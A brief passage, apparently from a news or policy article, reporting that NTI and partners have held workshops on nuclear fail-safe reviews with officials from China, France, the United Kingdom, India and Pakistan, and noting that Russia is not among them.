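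Other countries have shown some interest. NTI and its partners have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Russia, which has the other large nuclear arsenal, is not on that list.
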